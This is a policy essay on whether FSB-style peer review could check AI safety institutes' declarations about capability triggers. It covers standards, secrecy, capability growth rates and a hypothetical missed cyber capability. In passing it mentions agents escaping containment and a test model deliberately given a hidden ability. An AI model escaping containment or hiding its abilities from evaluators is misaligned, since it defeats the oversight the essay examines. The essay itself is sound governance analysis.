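A capability trigger is a defined level of AI capability that sets off an agreed duty, such as halting training, once someone declares that it has been reached. How an institute makes that declaration is probably the most important thing to review, but there is very little to review yet.

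In Britain, the Commons committee listed the lack of definitions for unacceptable harms and risk thresholds as a weakness. It found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, the institute to supply the evidence and the new regulator to enforce the result. Under that arrangement, a review of the institute alone would not cover the ministers' decision or the regulator's enforcement.

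EU law has something a little like a trigger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation that went into a model, and the duties don't include a halt. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, which takes more judgement.

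A recent British case shows what happens without a trigger. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they remained highly uncertain. Burnham had the letter published the next day, set up a cabinet committee and called for an international agreement, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced.

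That warning was frank and got a quick response, but no rule obliged Burnham to respond. Another prime minister could have kept the letter private, and nobody outside government would have known about the institute's warning.

Even without an agreed trigger, reviewers could ask to see the procedure an institute would follow. The procedure should specify which results would count, how often testers must repeat them, who signs the declaration, how long the developer has to object and whether a minister can delay it. It should also protect scientists who disagree. If the director has never written the procedure down, the reviewers could report that as a finding. They could then give the institute an invented set of ambiguous results and watch it reach a decision, much as bank supervisors rehearse for a crisis.

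### Which standards could a reviewer apply?

Reviewers of AI institutes would have nothing as detailed as the FSB's standard for bank resolution. The documents they could use are these:

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The network's guidance, July 2026 | agreed by the members, not binding | running existing tests that software grades |
| NIST AI 800-2 | American draft, out for comment until March 2026, voluntary | similar tests, in more detail |
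| NIST AI 200-2 | American draft, out for comment until October 2026 | a method for designing assessments of many kinds of AI |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | voluntary for developers | among other things, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible |

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on the first of its drafts and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is deliberately flexible so that each organisation can fit it to its own goals. This flexibility is useful to evaluators but makes it harder for a reviewer to say that anyone departed from the framework.

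The network's guidance has a narrower scope than its title might suggest. Besides agents, it leaves out these kinds of test:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- assessments that need a specialist, such as a virologist
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful that they couldn't do before

An institute would probably rely on several of these before declaring a model dangerous. The guidance also excludes how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. In 2024 the members said they would work together on interpretation, among other things, and a capability trigger depends on it completely.

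The members also did not promise to follow the guidance themselves. They wrote it for third-party evaluators who test AI for businesses and governments. A reviewer could reasonably hold the members to their own advice, but an institute could just as reasonably reply that its work on agents or biological threats falls outside the guidance.

Burnham's office said the UK institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Governments would still have to adopt them, which could take a while, judging by the FSB's experience with Basel III.

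For now, a reviewer could fairly say that an institute had kept poor records, skipped a check on its marking or let an agent escape. It would be much harder to say that its conclusion about a model was wrong, because there is no agreed minimum of testing or level of evidence at which an institute should raise concerns.

A test with a known answer would be one way round this. Chemical laboratories check their accuracy by analysing identical samples whose contents the organiser already knows. The network could similarly train a model to have a particular hidden ability, give the model to every institute for the same number of days, and see which institutes found the ability. An institute that missed it would have failed by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But an ability planted for a test may be easier or harder to find than one in a real model, so a good result wouldn't prove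 that the institute would catch the next dangerous model.

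## Would an FSB-style review discipline AI safety institutes?

No one has run an FSB-style review of an AI safety institute, so any answer is an argument from analogy. The related schemes that researchers have proposed for AI are a useful starting point.

### Has anyone proposed reviewing national AI authorities?

The first detailed proposals date from 2023, before most of the institutes existed, so they were mainly about national regulators.

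Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and perhaps check whether they did. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead examine each country's rules and sometimes their enforcement, as the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping do. Or inspectors could visit large data centres, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. An FSB review falls between self-reporting and the FATF. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive checks to be harder to agree on, which is a problem if only those checks work.

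In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack argued in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries would be enough to start the scheme.

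Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave this to the others. The proposal includes a clever optional rule to address this: no country could get a certificate unless its own law already contained the trade bans. The penalty would then apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. In the FSB, by contrast, the Plenary has to agree before the chair can send even a stern letter.

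The report had two authors who worked for Microsoft, and several of Ho's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Trager and colleagues wanted home governments to keep oversight of their own companies so that foreign inspectors wouldn't learn technical secrets. That concern is reasonable, but companies would also like this arrangement.

Later proposals give the institutes a bigger role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which they would decide how much computing power brings a model under regulation. If they judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development, which is in effect a capability trigger. The paper recommends audits of companies and inspections of computing facilities, but no check on an institute that gets its judgement wrong.

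*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the institutes harmonise their testing through their network and improve it for each new generation of models. It likens this work to the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. The comparison is generous, because states accept IAEA inspections under binding agreements and the network's members have accepted no such agreement.

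In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" partly modelled on the FSB. They mainly wanted to stop AI from destabilising the world, and they did not work out a system of peer review.

The FSB itself is unlikely to review AI safety institutes, since its staff are not equipped to judge a test for biological weapons. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, has nonetheless urged regulators to make the safe release of advanced models a priority, because autonomous systems could exploit weak cyber defences and spread disruption through the financial system, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. An AI body could still borrow parts of the FSB's structure. The FSB reaches about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through six regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair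 warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), and a similar arrangement could include countries that have no AI institute.

### Does AI meet the conditions for a useful review?

Seven conditions seem to matter most, and finance doesn't fully meet all of them either.

| Condition | Finance | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | yes for some topics, such as bank resolution | only for automated tests, and not binding |
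| A duty to be reviewed | yes, as a condition of FSB membership | no |
| Enough competent peers without a stake | many competent peers, most with some stake | few competent peers, some with a large stake |
| Access to secret and commercial material | limited | probably more limited |
| Speed | slow, but faster than most reforms | too slow to catch an error about one model |
| A consequence for failure | rarely more than embarrassment | none so far |
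| Power to fix what reviewers find | partial, since new laws need a parliament | over its own methods, but usually not over companies |

Under its Handbook, the FSB specifies in a country review's terms of reference which standards, if any exist, the reviewers will use. Reviewers of an AI institute would have almost no standards to apply to a declaration about a capability trigger.

The usual standards bodies may not fill this gap soon. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that the main international bodies work slowly, typically revising a standard every five years. The paper compared three groups of countries that could work on standards with the institutes' help. A group of like-minded countries would be the fastest and could agree on safety thresholds, but outsiders might not accept the result as legitimate. The United States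 and China could more plausibly agree on basics such as incident response plans. A worldwide group would be the most legitimate, but slow and with less expertise. The quickest route to a standard for capability triggers would therefore leave out China, whose companies also build advanced models.

The network could copy the FSB and make reviews a condition of membership. But a country that left the FSB would lose its influence over rules that affect its banks, while an institute that left the network would lose little more than a part in some joint tests and in writing guidance. The American centre, which has orders to guard against foreign regulation, might decide it could do without them.

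The main difficulty in staffing the reviews would be finding people who know how to test the most advanced models. The workload would be small. At 15 to 30 person-weeks per review, three reviews a year would take 45 to 90 person-weeks, or one to two full-time jobs shared among ten members. Thurnherr (2025) pointed out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes have more direct access to information because leading AI companies are based in their countries. The best-qualified reviewers of the British institute may therefore be Americans, who may have a stake in the review because many of the models the institute tests come from American companies. A reviewer from Kenya would have less of a stake, but might never have tested an unreleased model.

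Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than in finance. Thurnherr proposed sorting information by two questions: could it include a company's secrets, and could a leak help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? The answers produce three groups:

- Institutes should share evaluation standards and lessons about running an institute by default.
- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods and on results from models that companies have since released.
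- They should not, by default, give the whole network access to unreleased models or the results of tests on them, though they might share these with a trusted ally.

The first group contains roughly what an FSB team would ask for in a questionnaire. Reviewers would need the third group to judge a declaration about a new model. A team of four under a confidentiality agreement is much less likely to leak than a whole network, so an institute could accept Thurnherr's argument and still let the team in. But the companies would also have to trust the team, since most institutes rely on the companies' goodwill for access.

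The FATF's reviews have consequences because banks protect themselves by avoiding countries on its list. AI has no obvious equivalent, since a business that buys access to a model has little reason to care whether the institute that tested it keeps good records. Aviation may be a better guide. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't from operating in the United States. A government with a large enough market could do something similar for AI without waiting for an international organisation.

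An institute could quickly fix some problems, such as poor records or a test that ends too early. But it couldn't make a company hand over a model sooner, and most institutes couldn't stop a training run. Reviewers would have to direct recommendations about those powers to the government. The FSB's members include finance ministries, so some of the people who can propose new laws take part in its decisions. The institutes' network consists mostly of technical bodies, so a harsh report might never reach a minister.

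### How much would AI change during a review?

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

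To find the number of doublings in a review, divide the length of the review by the doubling time. A country review takes six to nine months, so at four months per doubling it spans between 1.5 and 2.25 doublings. The table also shows the result for faster and slower progress:

| Task length doubles every | Growth during one review | Doublings in an eight-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 to 8 times | 32 |
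| 4 months | about 3 to 5 times | 24 |
| 7 months | about 2 times | about 14 |

Twenty-four doublings would multiply the length of task a model can do by almost 17 million. A model that can do a 16-hour task today would then be able to do one that takes a person more than 130,000 working years. This calculation shows that the trend can't sensibly be extended over a full FSB cycle, and is not a forecast. It also shows that a review schedule designed for banks is no use for AI.

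Even the short-term figures are uncertain. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and one model had already reached that level by spring 2026, so it is hard to know whether the trend has continued since. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model could become dangerous in biology without getting better at long programming jobs. Progress could also slow if money or chips run short.

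A network of AI safety institutes could finish a review cycle in less than the FSB's eight years, because the FSB has 25 member jurisdictions to review. At three reviews a year, a network of ten could review every member in three years and four months. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would still double ten times in that period, making it about 1,000 times as long.

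But some findings become outdated faster than others. A conclusion about one model may be useless within months, but an institute that stops its tests when the money runs out, or lets a minister delay its reports, will probably still have the same problem two doublings later.

### What if an institute missed a dangerous capability?

Suppose several countries have agreed to halt the training of any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. An institute gives a new model 20 attempts of eight hours each, and every attempt fails. The institute declares that the model has not reached the trigger, and training continues.

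The declaration is wrong. In several attempts the model was close to succeeding when time ran out, and this is visible in the institute's log. The other institutes are suspicious and start a review at once. This assumption is generous, because the FSB normally settles its programme once a year. They follow the FSB's procedure, and the review takes nine months: four for preparation, three for consultation and two for evaluation.

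| Month | What happens | What the reviewers know | Length of task AI can do, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | the network agrees the scope, picks a team and approves a questionnaire | the institute's public statement | 1.4 times |
| 3–4 | the institute answers | its written procedure, the 20 attempts and the eight-hour limit | 2 times |
| 5–6 | follow-up questions and a brief visit | perhaps that some testers wanted longer attempts | 2.8 times |
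| 7 | the institute comments on the draft | the institute's defence of its method | 3.4 times |
| 8–9 | the other members debate, approve and publish the report | how far the institute's delegation disputes it | 4.8 times |
| 21–33 | the institute sends a progress note | what the institute says it has changed | about 40 to 300 times |

The last column gives the position at the end of each period, with a doubling every four months. The final row is especially uncertain because it extends the trend for up to 33 months.

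A good reviewer would suspect the eight-hour limit by month four and ask what the model was doing when the time ran out. The institute could truthfully reply that no attempt had succeeded. The reviewers would have no right to read the log, so they would probably recommend that the institute "consider" longer attempts. By then the company might have released the model and started training its successor. The FSB's procedure would not suspend the original declaration during the review.

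The prospect of a review might have prevented the mistake, because a director who expects foreign experts to ask about the time limit has a reason to extend it beforehand. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely the reviewers are to look at a particular test. If the institute tests ten models a year, and a team comes every three years and four months to look closely at three tests, the team would examine about one test in eleven. That might be enough to make the director careful if the reviewers picked the tests themselves without warning, but the effect would be much weaker if the institute helped choose them, as FSB members help choose the topics of their own reviews.

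### Which changes to the procedure would help most?

If the reviewers could read the case file during their visit, they would know by month six that the declaration was unsound. But they would still publish in month nine unless a separate rule let them warn other governments immediately. An institute could reduce the risk of leaks by letting them read the file only on its premises. According to Trager and colleagues, the IAEA lets only a few staff see intelligence that governments give it, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes breaches.

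An independent retest by a second institute would be better still. That institute could spend more time testing the same model and might have an answer in six weeks. The British and American institutes have set some precedent by jointly testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A retest would also give the reviewers evidence not chosen by the first institute.

A retest helps more if the two institutes make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and a positive result from either one triggers the halt. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the danger only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they use the same prompts and the same time limit, they may miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the danger could stay close to 30%. A retest also makes false alarms more likely. If each institute independently has a 5% chance of flagging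 a safe model as dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. The second institute should therefore design its own test, and the countries should agree beforehand what happens if the results differ.

A standing team would save most of the preparation stage, since its reviewers and questionnaire would already be in place. The FSB's Handbook allows something similar, a roster of experts for topics that come up often. But the consultation and evaluation stages together take at least four months, or one more doubling. To be faster, the team would have to publish its findings before the other members had debated them, and governments would dislike that. A permanent team might also become too friendly with the institutes it visits regularly.

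A grade such as "declaration not adequately supported" would attract more attention, as the FSB's ratings did in 2026, but it would not change what the reviewers know or when they know it. The institute's delegation would also fight much harder over the wording, because it is easier to dispute whether eight hours was long enough than whether a law exists.

A fixed deadline would help mainly if missing it had a consequence. For example, a declaration might be provisional for 60 days, after which training would have to stop unless a second institute had confirmed it. The company and the institute would then both want a quick check, whereas under the FSB's procedure a delay lets training continue. Companies would reasonably complain if a shortage of testers held up a harmless model. The second institute would also be under pressure to approve models quickly, so a deadline without enough staff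 could make testing worse.

The retest and the deadline would probably help most, especially together. The mistake might then be found in six weeks, when task length had grown by only about 30%. But this would be more like asking a second laboratory to analyse a sample, with a rule about what to do in the meantime, and would have little in common with an FSB review.

### What could an ordinary review still do well?

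The best argument for an FSB-style review is that it could improve how institutes work between emergencies, which affects every test they run. This benefit doesn't depend on the review catching a particular mistake.

Sharing methods is the easiest benefit to get. An institute that has learned to recognise when a model is close to success can teach the others, and Thurnherr says institutes should share this kind of knowledge by default. The FSB also uses its reviews to look for recurring weaknesses and gaps in the standards. If reviewers found that four institutes had each set time limits according to their budgets, the network could write guidance on time limits.

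Smaller institutes could gain the most from an FSB-style review. Trager and colleagues give an example from aviation. After an international audit in 2016 identified what the Kyrgyz Republic needed, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and other countries donated places on courses. A review could bring similar help to an AI safety institute that has good scientists but nobody who knows how to contain an AI agent.

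A review could also support a weak institute against its own government. Four foreign experts could complain that the institute has too little money or no legal access to models without sounding self-interested, as its director might. This would work best where parliament or the press was already interested, as in Britain.

Finally, a review could expose lax testing. An institute might claim to have tested a model thoroughly when it had spent two days on it and run each question once. Experienced testers would spot this quickly, even without access to secret material. Outside reviewers are also more credible than an institute vouching for itself. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company, saying that people would have less faith in a sign that said the building's owner had inspected the lift.

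### Could a review make things worse?

The most serious danger is false reassurance. If reviewers praise an institute's procedures, a minister may later quote the praise to defend a declaration about a model the reviewers never saw. The public is unlikely to notice the difference. An institute with a good report might also become less careful, and a government might use the report as a reason not to give anyone stronger powers.

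Reviews could also make the institutes too similar. Thurnherr warned that sharing too much could create a research "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same methods. Reviewers tend to recommend what works at their own institutes, and an institute can easily win praise by copying them. Over time, the institutes would become more likely to miss the same dangerous capabilities, so a retest by a second institute would be worth much less.

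The work would also take up scarce staff time. Reviewers would spend the equivalent of one or two full-time jobs a year on it, and the person best able to review a test for biological weapons is probably busy running such tests at their own institute. The institute under review would have to answer questionnaires and prepare for visits, which could delay a small institute's testing of a new model.

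There is also a political risk that governments might agree to peer review because it looks responsible and commits them to very little. A weak system may be all that is available at first. It could become stronger as governments get used to it, or they could point to it for years as proof that they had acted. The FSB's history offers some support for both possibilities. Its members gave reviewers better access in 2014, but they have not required follow-up notes to be published.

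An FSB-style review of an institute's methods, records, security and independence would probably be worth trying, but I would not rely on it to decide whether a model had reached a capability trigger. The reviewers could limit the risk of false reassurance by stating on the first page which models they had examined, whether they had seen the raw results, and when their information was last up to date.
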